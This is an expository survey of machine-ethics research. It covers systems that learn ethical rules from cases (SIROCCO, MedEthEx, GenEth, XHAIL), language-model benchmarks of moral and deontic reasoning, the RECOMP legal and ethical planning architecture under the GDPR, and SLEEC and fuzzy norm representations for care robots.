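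An engineering code may require engineers to protect the public and to keep their clients' affairs confidential. Suppose an engineer finds an unsafe wall in a block of flats, and the owner, who is trying to sell the building, asks her to tell nobody. The code does not mention walls or sales, so she cannot deduce from its wording what either principle requires. McLaren thinks it is difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define such principles so that people could apply them by deduction. However, experts who explain a decision often link a principle to particular facts of the case. Over many cases, these links define the principle through examples.

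SIROCCO retrieves the principles and past cases likely to be relevant to a new case. It is not a logic program, and it does not judge who acted rightly. McLaren found that SIROCCO made better predictions with the experts' links than without them, and that it also outperformed a program that searched the full text. The wording of a code therefore leaves out much of what experts know about applying it, but a program can recover some of this knowledge from their decisions.

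### Four medical cases

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted programs that would reach a verdict. They adopted Ross's view that several prima facie duties can bear on one act, and looked for a way to decide which duty prevails, a decision Ross had left to judgment. *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines*, by Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, describes the Andersons' early program W.D., which gave each duty a weight, added up the weighted scores for each act and let a trainer correct the weights.

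Anderson, Anderson and Armen's later program MedEthEx uses inductive logic programming (ILP), machine learning that produces logical rules from judged examples. It addresses one type of dilemma, in which a patient has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, to benefit the patient and to respect the patient's autonomy. These three duties can combine in 18 ways, and the program needed only four training cases to find a principle that covered the rest.

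Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, quote the principle in words. The health worker should challenge a decision that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would violate the duty to avoid harm at all, or would severely violate the duty to benefit the patient. As a logic program, this is:

```
challenge(P) :- not_fully_autonomous(P), refusal_harms(P).
challenge(P) :- not_fully_autonomous(P), loses_great_benefit(P).
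```

Suppose a man refuses an injection because he is terrified of needles, though he will probably lose a foot without it. If his terror makes the decision less than fully autonomous, the health worker should try again under the upper rule. If he has instead refused such injections all his life on religious grounds and understands the risk, neither rule applies and the worker should accept his decision.

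The principle is short and sensible, but someone still has to decide whether terror makes a decision less than fully autonomous. The program replaces one broad moral term, "justified", with a few narrower ones. This helps a nurse, who can probably judge how frightened a patient is more easily than whether overruling him is justified.

EthEl applies the same approach to a system that reminds patients to take their medication. When a patient refuses, it must decide whether to notify an overseer. In a case that Hooker and Kim discuss, the medication would only make the patient a little more comfortable. The scores for avoiding harm, benefiting the patient and respecting autonomy, in that order, are:

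```
notify:         (0,  1, -2)
do not notify:  (0, -1,  2)
```

A positive number means the act satisfies the duty, and a negative number means the act violates it. The Andersons follow two specialists in medical ethics in taking "do not notify" to be the right answer. The program uses such answers as training data.

### Six driving cases

GenEth lets an ethicist use this method in any field. Anderson and Anderson (2014) illustrate it with a car that can take control from its driver. They give the car five duties: to prevent collisions, stay in lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people.

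The ethicist scores both options on each duty and states which option is better. GenEth then subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. For example, when a driver weaves in and out of the lane with nothing ahead, taking control scores 1 for staying in lane and −1 for autonomy, while leaving the driver in control scores −1 and 1. Taking control is better, so the differences are 2 and −2. The differences for all six training cases are:

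| Situation | Better option | Collision | Lane | Autonomy | Speed limit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of lane, nothing ahead | Take control | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | Leave driver in control | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
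| 4. Driver brakes for a hay bale, with a car close behind | Take control | 1 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 0 |
| 6. Driver is about to hit a person and has not braked | Take control | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 |

GenEth makes a negative example from each case by swapping the two options, which reverses every sign. It then searches for a rule that covers all six cases and none of the reversed ones.

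GenEth does this by setting a minimum difference for each duty. Case 1 involves only collisions, lane and autonomy, so GenEth starts with a clause that requires a difference of at least −2 on each of these. That clause covers everything, including the reversed case. GenEth then raises the minimums until the clause no longer covers the reversed case, and raising the minimum for autonomy to −1 is enough. But the difference in autonomy in case 2 is −2, so the new clause doesn't cover that case. GenEth starts again and finds two clauses. One requires at least −1 for both lane and autonomy, which covers case 1, and the other requires at least 1 for lane, which covers case 2.

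If the ethicist enters two cases with identical scores and opposite verdicts, no rule can fit both. GenEth flags the contradiction, and the ethicist has to find a feature that only one of the cases has, or score an existing feature on a finer scale. This helps elicit knowledge because someone who cannot state a general rule about speeding may still be able to explain why the drive to the hospital is different.

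From the six cases, GenEth learned the following rule, written here as a logic program. `diff(D, A, B, N)` means that option A scores N more than option B on duty D:

```
preferable(A, B) :- diff(lane, A, B, N), N >= 1.
preferable(A, B) :- diff(collision, A, B, N), N >= 1.
preferable(A, B) :- diff(harm, A, B, N), N >= 1.
preferable(A, B) :-
    diff(speed, A, B, N), N >= 1,
    diff(harm, A, B, M), M >= -1.
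preferable(A, B) :-
    diff(lane, A, B, K), K >= -1,
    diff(autonomy, A, B, L), L >= -1,
    diff(speed, A, B, M), M >= -1,
    diff(harm, A, B, N), N >= -1.
```

In case 5, taking control scores 4 more on the speed limit and the same on harm, so the fourth clause makes taking control preferable. In case 3, taking control scores 2 more on the speed limit but 2 less on harm. The fourth clause does not apply, and the third makes leaving the driver in control preferable. GenEth derived this exception for medical emergencies from the ethicist's verdict on one trip to hospital, so nobody had to write it.

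A rule learned from six cases can also have dangerous gaps. Suppose a child runs into the road and the driver swerves into an empty lane, but the automatic system would steer back and hit the child. Taking control might score 2 more for staying in lane and 4 less for preventing harm. The first clause depends only on the lane score, so it favors taking control, while the third favors leaving the driver in control. The rule therefore treats the two options as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that a rule learned from so few cases will not cover everything, and they expect more cases to refine it. Entering the case of the child would force GenEth to narrow the first clause, but an ethicist would have to think of that case first.

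They prefer rules like this to fixed weights because they had proved in earlier work that weights cannot capture all the relationships between duties. The six driving cases do not need that flexibility, since a weight of 2 for each of the lane and harm duties and 1 for each of the others would give the right verdict in all of them. But the rule also lets a user trace each clause back to the cases that produced it and cite those cases to explain a decision.

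### Do ethicists agree with the program?

Anderson and Anderson used GenEth to learn principles in four domains: reminding patients about medication, reconsidering a refused treatment, search and rescue, and driving. They then asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions, and 123 of the 140 answers (about 88%) matched GenEth's.

This figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. About 60% of the questions were training cases, including six of the eight on driving. One of the ethicists was the project's own and agreed with GenEth every time. The other four agreed with it in 95 of their 112 answers, or 85%.

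A majority of the five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth on every question, and all five did on 17 of the 28. Most of the disagreement was about whether to try again to change a patient's mind, the same dilemma that MedEthEx addressed. Anderson and Anderson think a machine is less likely to handle such sensitive decisions anyway. Their test is reasonable evidence that ethicists share many judgments about everyday cases, but weaker evidence about how well the rules work in new cases, because only about 11 of the questions were new.

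### Completing a company's code of conduct

Dyoub and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure the importance of a duty on a scale from −2 to 2. They also use ILP, but their program learns from the facts of each case without scoring duties. They want it to detect when a company's customer-service staff break its code of conduct.

One code used in this work contains the promise "We shall ensure all correspondence is easy to understand, professional and accurate." A trainer shows the program what a word such as "professional" requires by entering customers' questions and the replies to them, and labeling each reply ethical or unethical.

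In one example, a customer asks about a product and an employee replies that it is environmentally friendly, which is irrelevant to what the customer needs. Dyoub and colleagues consider this dishonest because it uses an emotive slogan to make a sale. The program receives five replies. The trainer labels the three with irrelevant, sensitive slogans unethical and accepts the other two, which are relevant and contain no such slogan.

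The learning program, XHAIL, works in three steps. It first identifies the conclusions that it has to explain, in this case that each of the three replies is unethical. For each one, it then collects all the facts that could serve as conditions and replaces the particular reply with a variable. Finally, it removes conditions that it does not need to fit the examples. The result took less than two seconds:

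```
unethical(V) :-
    sensitive_slogan(V), not relevant(V), answer(V).
```

It is odd that both conditions remained after the last step, because either one alone would separate the three bad replies from the two good ones. The slogans were the only irrelevant replies. The examples therefore do not show whether a relevant slogan is acceptable, for instance when a customer asks which washing machine uses the least water. To settle this, the trainer would have to add such a reply and label it.

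Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues (2021), in *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues*, built this rule into a system that monitors a chat. If the system has no information about whether a slogan is relevant, it uses negation as failure to treat the slogan as irrelevant and reports the reply as unethical. If someone then adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the system withdraws the report. In effect, the company has to prove that its slogans are relevant. When no rule covers a reply, a human supervisor labels it and the system learns a new rule.

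A program that learns from one case at a time can overgeneralize at first. In another experiment by Dyoub and colleagues, a chatbot calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. The program learns from this case that all answers are unethical. It corrects this when the trainer accepts a reply supported by evidence. The trainer then rejects a reply that both exploits the customer's emotions and spreads a false belief, but accepts one that only exploits emotions. The program now has two rules, one against claims without evidence and one against spreading false beliefs.

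But Dyoub and colleagues also consider it unethical to manipulate customers by making them afraid or sad. No rule that fits the trainer's labels can forbid this, because the only available term, `exploitEmotions`, covers both a cheerful advertisement and a frightening one. The programmer has to choose the terms before learning begins, so the program cannot learn a distinction that those terms do not express.

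Some of the labels are also open to dispute. Dyoub and colleagues label it unethical to tell a customer that a competitor uses substandard materials, even if that is true, because it is unprofessional. The rule their program learned has no exception for safety, so it would also forbid an employee from warning a customer about a competitor's faulty ladder. The customer would probably want that warning, though the company may prefer that the employee say nothing.

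### Is an ethicist's judgment a good enough reason?

Hooker and Kim share the Andersons' aim of giving machines explicit ethical principles, but they object to deriving those principles from ethicists' intuitions, because an intuition that an act is wrong is not an argument that it is. If someone asks why the patient's refusal should stay private, a user of EthEl can cite the learned principle and the cases behind it, but the justification rests on an ethicist's opinion about those cases.

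Hooker and Kim add that intuitions vary with morally irrelevant features of a situation, and that ethicists' intuitions are no more reliable than other people's. Their support for the second claim is weak because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the review they cite is about whether ethicists act in line with their own ethical beliefs.

Their discussion of the medication case is more persuasive. They think an act violates a person's autonomy only if it interferes with that person's plans of action. A patient may prefer that the overseer not know, but notifying the overseer does not stop the patient from doing anything. On this view, the score of −2 for autonomy is a mistake, and any principle learned from it contains the same mistake.

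Hooker and Kim propose to derive principles from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. One principle resembles Kant's test of whether everyone could act in the same way, and rules out lying for convenience. Another forbids interfering with other people's plans unless they have consented. To show how this works, they change the medication case so that a patient whose refusal is reported loses some privileges, and arrive at a rule along these lines:

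```
notify(P) :- consented_to_notification(P), missed_dose(P).
```

If the patient agreed on arrival that missed doses would be reported and would have this consequence, notifying the overseer does not violate the patient's autonomy.

They claim that their method needs human judgment only about matters of fact, which seems too strong. By their definition, telling the neighbours about the refusal would not violate a patient's autonomy if it did not affect anything the patient planned to do. Their other principles might still forbid it. But someone who thinks that autonomy includes control over private information would reject the definition, probably by appealing to intuition about cases like this one.

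Hooker and Kim also argue that scores give absurd results when many people benefit. Suppose a company has an innocent manager sent to prison to raise its share price. If 10,000 shareholders each gain one point of benefit, the violation of the manager's autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh them, although −2 would be enough with only one shareholder. This is a good objection to programs that add up scores, such as W.D., but it has less force against GenEth, whose clauses compare each duty separately. A clause that preferred any option with a higher score for autonomy would protect the manager however many shareholders gained, though GenEth would learn such a clause only if its training cases supported it.

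The Andersons rely on ethicists partly because they credit them with "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters" (quoted by Hooker and Kim). They also maintain that ethicists agree about many particular cases, and they expect agreement to be easier about how machines should treat people than about how people should treat each other. Where ethicists do disagree, the Andersons think machines should not decide. GenEth can then help by showing whether the ethicists disagree about which features matter, how strongly each is present or how much weight it should have.

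Hooker and Kim reply that a machine cannot always avoid deciding. If a car can take control but doesn't, it has left the driver in charge, whether or not ethicists agree that it should. They seem right. For a device that reminds people to take their tablets, though, agreement among ethicists may be enough to act on, just as patients rely on agreement among doctors without being able to check it.

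### Using language models to supply the norms

Large language models are trained on a great deal of writing about right and wrong, so they may be able to provide norms that aren't written in any code. In professional ethics, *ProEthica* (2026) uses these models to find nine kinds of component, such as roles, principles and obligations, in the text of a case, and helps ethics committees compare the case with earlier decisions. Like SIROCCO, it uses past cases to show how a code applies.

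MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas, tests how well models recognise what matters in a case. Philosophers wrote a list of criteria for each dilemma, such as whether an answer identifies the people affected. When models discuss a dilemma freely, they typically meet only 60 to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers wrote lists while the models wrote essays, and an essay need not include every relevant point. They therefore asked the models to write lists of criteria too, and used another language model to check how much of the philosophers' lists they covered. The results for 100 dilemmas were:

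| Model | Coverage by the model's list (%) | Score for the model's free answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0 | 68.2 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86.2 | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 85.7 | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6 | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81.2 | 54.4 |

The models' lists cover most of what the philosophers thought relevant, so they could help someone draw up something like Ross's list of duties for a particular case. However, LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, did better on this measure than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its free answers were much worse. A model may therefore score well by listing many standard considerations, which even a weak model can do. Zhu and Lazar distinguish identifying considerations from weighing them, and a list does not settle which considerations should prevail.

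### Proving that a moral conclusion follows

In another approach, a model translates a moral argument into logic, as others have done with tax statutes, and separate software checks it. Farjami, Redondi and Valentino (2026), in *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI*, assembled 103 short arguments, 47 of which involve reasoning typical of bioethics. In one, a patient severely confused by a fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The premises include that one should respect autonomy and that promoting wellbeing is good. The conclusion is that one ought to give the treatment. The explanation linking them is that the patient is not competent to decide, so the refusal is no longer a reason against treatment.

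The model translates all of this into formulas, and a theorem prover tries to derive the conclusion. If the proof fails, the prover returns the step that failed and the model revises the explanation, up to three times. Farjami and colleagues tested two models, GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model, with four logics. GPT-4o did best with standard deontic logic, reaching a valid explanation for 80 of the 103 arguments (77.67%). Both models did poorly with ordinary first-order logic, which has no built-in operator for obligation. The other two logics were more expressive deontic logics designed to handle contrary-to-duty obligations, and they led to more errors in the formulas.

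A successful proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises and the explanation, but not that any of these is acceptable. When a proof fails, the model can add the missing premise. For the patient with the fever, it could add that confused patients ought to receive any treatment that might help them. The proof would then succeed, but the same premise would also allow a proof that doctors ought to operate on a confused patient for a minor complaint. Someone still has to read the added premise and decide whether to accept it.

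Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025), in *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can reason correctly about obligation and permission at all. In their main test, each of 640 problems has one premise and one conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. Their five models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The percentages of correct answers were:

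| Model | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.2 | 97.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 81.4 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78.8 | 94.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3 | 73.3 |
| Phi-4 | 82.5 | 80.9 |

The content of the statements affected the results, although only their logical form should have mattered. When given no worked examples, GPT-4o was right 94% of the time on statements that agreed with common sense, but only 72% of the time on statements that conflicted with it, such as "It is not obligatory to care for your children". This could be a serious fault in a program that has to apply an unusual ethical code exactly as written.

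Most models did badly at inferring permission from obligation. According to the answer key, "You must take care of your health" implies "You can choose to take care of your health". GPT-4o rejected this inference because having a choice suggests that one may also choose not to. That is a sensible reading of the English, so the question may be at fault.

The answer key also departs from standard deontic logic in places. In that logic, "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie", because a statement always implies that either it or something else is true. Most people find this absurd, so Ozeki and colleagues count the inference as invalid. The models tended to accept it, so they were marked wrong for an inference that is valid in standard deontic logic.

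### What to compare an answer with

Consistency is the easiest standard to check, and GenEth checks it automatically. The check can show that something is wrong with a set of judgments, but it can't show that they are right. If an ethicist gave the opposite verdict in all six driving cases and reversed the duties to match, GenEth would learn an equally consistent rule, under which the car should not intervene when the driver is about to hit someone.

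A doctrine provides more guidance. If a hospital adopts the principles of Hooker and Kim, a reader can check the program against them. Dyoub and colleagues similarly say of customer service that once someone has specified what counts as ethical behaviour, one can prove that a program meets the specification. They add that there are no objective, measurable criteria for evaluating moral machines, so such a proof does not help people who disagree about the specification.

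Public judgment is another possible standard. *Taking Principles Seriously* contrasts formalised principles with systems trained on what ordinary people consider fair, for example in how self-driving cars behave. Such a system can learn what passengers will accept, which matters to a car maker. But Hart's warning about accepted morality applies here. If most people share a prejudice, the system will learn it, and this will count as a success when the system is tested against public opinion.

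Experts are less likely to make that mistake, but they can share prejudices, and a program cannot match all of them when they disagree. The Andersons have suggested a comparative test that does not need an answer key. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that summarises research articles, an evaluator compares decisions made by people with decisions made by a machine and judges which are more ethical. This allows the machine to do better than the people, but the result still depends on the evaluator's own moral views.

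Expert answer keys can also have ordinary faults. Zhu and Lazar found that 44% of the philosophers' lists in MoReBench broke the benchmark's own requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those lists to comply and marked the models' original answers again, scores rose by 18.4 percentage points on average.

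## Legal and ethical norms in one system, since 2018

Software that acts for people has to make decisions even while they disagree about hard moral cases. One way to need less agreement is to use written law to determine which actions are available, and ethical norms only to choose among those. RECOMP, a French, German and Japanese research project that began in March 2021, built a system of this kind. On the French research agency ANR's project page, *Research on Real Time Compliance Mechanism for AI*, the coordinator, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, describes legal norms as hard constraints, which the software must satisfy, and ethical norms as soft constraints, which it should satisfy as much as possible.

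### A legal filter and an ethical ranking

*Multi-agent Online Planning Architecture for Real-time Compliance* (Hayashi, Mitsikas and colleagues, 2023) describes a system of four programs. A planner generates sequences of actions that would complete a task, starting with the lowest-cost plan. It sends each plan to a legal checker written in PROLEG, the language that attaches exceptions to the conclusions they defeat. An ethical checker written in Prolog ranks the plans that pass, and a fourth program carries out the best one. In an earlier version, Hisashi Hayashi and Ken Satoh wrote legal norms into the conditions for each task and ethical norms into its cost. Separate checkers let legal and ethical specialists maintain their own rules.

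The planner stops once it has a set number of legal plans, so a plan that costs more but ranks higher ethically may never reach the ethical checker. The published example is small enough for the planner to consider every plan.

In that example, an employment company wants to recommend jobs to a user. It has to send the user's personal data to another server for processing and then send the recommendations back. The planner makes four choices, each with two options:

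- which dataset to use, D1 or D2
- which intermediate server to send it through, node 1 or node 2
- which process to run on it, p1 or p2
- which intermediate server to send the recommendations back through, node 1 or node 2

This gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 plans. Node 2 is the only server outside the European Union.

The legal checker applies the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, and accepts a plan only if every action in it is legal. Its rule for transfers is, in outline:

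```
legal(transfer(Data, From, To, Purpose)) <=
    personal(Data), gdpr_applies(From),
    consent(Data, Purpose).
```

The user has not authorised the company to use some of the data in D2 for job recommendations. The checker therefore removes the eight plans that use D2 and passes the eight that use D1.

The destination, `To`, does not appear in this rule's conditions. Hayashi and colleagues say the checker also tests whether the destination meets the GDPR's requirements, but they print only part of the program, so that test may be in the part they omit. The checker contains no other law and treats anything outside the GDPR's scope as legal.

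### Choosing among the eight legal plans

The ethical checker uses six soft norms, which rank plans without forbidding any. They favour using fewer categories of personal data, using less sensitive data, keeping data inside the EU, using safer servers, using less busy servers, and running the less biased process. The first two rank all eight plans equally, because every plan uses D1. The other four rank them as follows, where 1 is best:

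| Plan | Route there | Process | Route back | Region | Safety | Efficiency | Bias | Points | Final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 1 | p1 | Node 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | Node 1 | p1 | Node 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | Node 2 | p1 | Node 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | Node 2 | p1 | Node 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 5 | Node 1 | p2 | Node 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 3 |
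| 6 | Node 1 | p2 | Node 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 7 | Node 2 | p2 | Node 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | Node 2 | p2 | Node 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 |

The points come from Copeland's rule, a voting method that compares two plans at a time. Each norm counts as one vote for the plan it ranks higher. The plan with more votes gets a point, and a tie gives each plan half a point. Between Plans 1 and 4, for example, the region and safety norms favor Plan 1 and the efficiency norm favors Plan 4, so Plan 1 gets the point. Plan 1 wins all seven of its comparisons, so the company sends the data through node 1 in both directions. Hayashi and colleagues chose this rule because it always selects the plan that beats every other plan, if one exists.

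The designers chose the six norms and, for simplicity, weighted them equally. Both choices affect the result. The plans rank the same on region and safety here, so a plan that uses node 2 loses two votes. If the designers had combined these two norms into a single norm of protecting data, Plans 1 to 4 would have tied on 5.5 points each. If efficiency has twice the weight of each other norm, the same tie occurs, and if it has three times the weight, Plan 4 wins every comparison.

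The framework also lets designers put one class of norms above another. The checker then compares plans on the higher class first and uses the lower class only to break ties. Suppose a company puts efficiency above everything else. Plans 4 and 8 tie for first place, because both use the less busy node in each direction. The remaining norms favour Plan 4, whose process is less biased. The company therefore sends the user's data out of the EU on the way to the processing server, and sends the recommendations out of the EU again on the way back. The law and the facts are the same as before, and the program has applied its norms correctly both times. (The printed formula would actually leave Plans 4 and 8 tied, because it never gets past the highest class. Hayashi and colleagues call the comparison lexicographic, though, which means going on to the next class after a tie.)

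Hayashi and colleagues count efficiency as an ethical norm because a faster service benefits users more. Someone else might consider it a commercial matter and exclude it from the vote.

### When a server fails

The system can change its plan while it is running. Suppose the company has chosen Plan 1 and finished processing the data when node 1 fails. The planner makes a new plan that sends the recommendations back through node 2, and both checkers examine it. Plan 1 ranked highest because it kept everything inside the EU, but the new plan sends the recommendations outside the EU. The norm about regions cannot prevent this because it only ranks plans, and no better plan remains. If it were a hard constraint, the user would get no recommendations until node 1 recovered.

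Mitsikas, Schäfermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed Component Interoperation and Execution for Norm-Based Real-time Compliance*, turned the checkers into separate services that any planner can query. The planner sends the relevant facts, such as where each server is, with every query. The legal checker reports whether a plan passes, and the ethical checker returns the number of the best plan. The reply does not include an explanation for a user who asks why her data went abroad, though a programmer could build one from the rankings.

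### Rules with "unless"

RECOMP's designers sort norms into legal and ethical ones before they write any rules. In 2022, Beverley Townsend and colleagues proposed a method that does not need this step. It produces SLEEC rules, which can be social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural. Philosophers, lawyers and people who know the setting start from general principles and a list of what a robot can do. They draft a rule, look for conflicts, and refine the rule until they have resolved them.

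*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues, 2024) describes how to translate rules of these kinds into logic. One example is a rule for a nursing-home robot. When a resident asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them. If she is undressed, it should leave them closed and tell her why, unless she is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

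They read "A unless B" as "if not B, then A". It is tempting to add "if B, then not A", but the sentence does not imply this. Someone who hears that Ana will attend the meeting unless she is in Rome may assume that she will miss it if she is there. But the speaker can add that Ana might still join remotely, and this does not contradict the first statement. In a SLEEC rule, the words "in which case" say what happens if B is true. "A unless B, in which case C" therefore means "if not B, then A, and if B, then C". Applying this twice to the curtains gives a short program:

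```
open :- asks, dressed.
open :- asks, not dressed, distressed.
keep_closed :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
explain :- asks, not dressed, not distressed.
```

Each conclusion is an obligation, so `open` means the robot ought to open the curtains. If the resident asks while undressed and calm, the program derives that the robot should keep them closed and explain. If she is undressed and highly distressed, it derives only that the robot should open them.

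Troquard and colleagues also give a version in classical logic, and the two differ when the robot lacks information. Suppose its camera is broken and its only information is that the resident has asked for the curtains to be opened. In classical logic no particular obligation follows, because she may or may not be dressed. The program uses negation as failure, so it treats her as undressed and calm and keeps the curtains closed. Assuming that she is undressed is cautious, but assuming that she is calm is risky because she may be in distress.

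The translation needs no deontic logic, since it treats an obligation as another statement that can be true or false. Troquard and colleagues think this is enough because the experts have already resolved the conflicts. But the logic does not define `open` and `keep_closed` as incompatible. If a second rule required closed curtains during a heatwave, the program could derive both obligations without reporting a problem. A programmer would have to add an integrity constraint to prevent this.

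Longer rules translate less neatly because each line repeats the conditions above it. A rule with ten "unless" clauses has 11 conditions, which appear 76 times in its translation. Troquard and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a set of SLEEC rules implies a given obligation is coNP-complete. The obligation does not follow if there is a situation in which all the rules hold and the obligation does not. Such a counterexample is quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly, and thirty yes-or-no facts already allow more than a billion situations.

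The proof starts from a type of puzzle known to be hard, made up of statements such as "A or B or C". Each statement can be rewritten as a SLEEC rule, such as "if not A, then C, unless B". A fast method for SLEEC rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly. Troquard and colleagues also find an easier case, in which every condition is a negative statement and every obligation is a positive one. The general result matters little for a robot that has already sensed every condition, because it only needs to check which line of the curtain rule applies. The difficulty arises when facts are unknown and many rules interact.

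### Degrees of dress and distress

The curtain rule treats "undressed" and "highly distressed" as either true or false. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes representing them with fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1.

The resident can score her clothes. In the example, a top scores 0.4, trousers or a skirt 0.5, a nightgown 0.8, a dress 1, and socks or a hat 0.1. She counts as dressed if the total reaches a threshold that she sets, here 0.8. A top and trousers are enough, at 0.9, but trousers and socks come to only 0.6. A second pair of socks adds nothing, because the robot counts only the highest score within each category.

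The procedure also counts each score value only once. If another resident gave both shirts and trousers 0.4, the robot would count 0.4 once and treat her as undressed even when she was wearing both.

For distress, the robot uses age, blood pressure, heart rate and temperature. It works out how well each reading fits labels such as "old" or "high", and then applies rules such as "if the person is old and all three readings are high, distress is high". A rule is only as strong as its worst-fitting condition. If the readings fit its four conditions to degrees of 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.7, the rule has a strength of 0.4. The robot then takes a weighted average:

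```
distress = (0.2 × low + 0.5 × medium + 0.8 × high)
           / (low + medium + high)
```

Here `low`, `medium` and `high` are the total strengths of the rules with those conclusions. If the result is above 0.6, the robot treats the resident as highly distressed and opens the curtains even if she is undressed.

Assadi and Inverardi justify 0.6 by claiming that "high" dominates above that value, but their formula does not support this. If only the medium and high rules apply, the formula gives 0.65 when the two are equally strong, and 0.6 when the high rules have just a third of the total strength. The distress score in their own example is 0.635, so the medium rules could well be the stronger ones.

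They also replace "unless" with "if ... else", because they think that treating "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies. For the curtains, their version gives the same results as that of Troquard and colleagues. Their general pattern is less reliable. It turns "when P, do A, unless Q, in which case do B" into "if P, do A, else if Q, do B". If P is the resident's request, the robot opens the curtains whenever she asks, even if she is undressed. Their curtain rule avoids this only because it starts with "if the user is dressed".

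The scores help with vague words. Residents differ about what counts as dressed, and a threshold lets each of them decide for herself. Assadi and Inverardi also present the method as a way to resolve the dilemma between privacy and health, but it contributes less to that. The rule already puts high distress above privacy, and the scores only determine when it applies. The robot does not weigh one degree against the other, so it treats a resident with a clothing score of 0.7 the same as one who is naked. No statute sets the distress threshold of 0.6. The designers chose it themselves, whereas a legislature can fix an age limit of 18 even though people mature at different rates.

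### Should ethical norms be softer than legal ones?

Hayashi and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers usually let ethical norms decide what is permissible, as most of the programs for trolley cases do. The builders of the first supervisor for Pac-Man go further and hold that ethical and legal norms differ in origin but not in their logical consequences. Their supervisor can therefore enforce either kind with the same rules.

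This seems right about inference. If an agent ought not to read a patient's file, the same conclusions follow whether the norm comes from a statute or from conscience. But it does not settle which norm should give way in a conflict, which is the question RECOMP's distinction between hard and soft addresses.

Recent work mostly treats legal and ethical norms alike. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) uses defeasible rules to represent legal, social and ethical norms. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) reserves "inviolable" for physical limits. A car cannot pass through a wall, but it can break the speed limit, and its owner may then have to pay a fine. On this view, RECOMP's legal norms are hard constraints only because its designers decided that the software should never break them.

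*Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (2026) describes a stricter agent, which carries out a plan only if it can prove that the plan is permissible. RECOMP's legal checker instead treats actions that the GDPR does not cover as permissible. If somebody forgets to encode a law, RECOMP may therefore carry out an illegal plan. The same omission may cause the stricter agent to refuse a harmless plan.

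The philosopher Ava Thomas Wright defends a sharp division between law and ethics. Her 2018 thesis, *Rightful Machines*, follows Kant in separating duties of right, which are duties of justice that a state may enforce, from duties of virtue, which it may not. Force can make people behave correctly out of fear, but it can't make them act for ethical reasons, which acting ethically requires. Wright concludes that machines should follow duties of right, because machines that enforced one group's ethical ideals would be managing everyone else's lives.

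She also expects duties of right to be easier to program. A promise is binding in ethics whatever form it takes, but a contract is binding in law only if it meets public criteria, such as an offer and an acceptance. A program can check those criteria without information about why anyone signed. The argument is strongest where people cannot agree about ethics, and Wright's *A Kantian Course Correction for Machine Ethics* describes disputes over which moral theory to adopt as notoriously intractable.

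*Rightful Machines and Dilemmas* applies the distinction to trolley cases. Nobody may push the man off the footbridge, because the duty not to kill him is a duty of right, while the duty to help the five people on the track is only ethical. The case of the driver of a runaway trolley is harder, because steering either way kills someone and both duties not to kill are duties of right. Comparing the number of deaths does not resolve the conflict, because justice does not allow anyone to violate one person's rights for the greater good. Only a legislature, a court or another public authority can resolve it, and either answer would be legitimate.

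For example, a self-driving car can avoid five people illegally crossing a motorway only by hitting a motorcyclist. If the law makes the manufacturer pay for every death regardless of fault, the manufacturer will program the car to swerve, since compensating for one death costs less than compensating for five. If the law instead denies compensation to people who were at fault, the manufacturer will program the car to go straight on.

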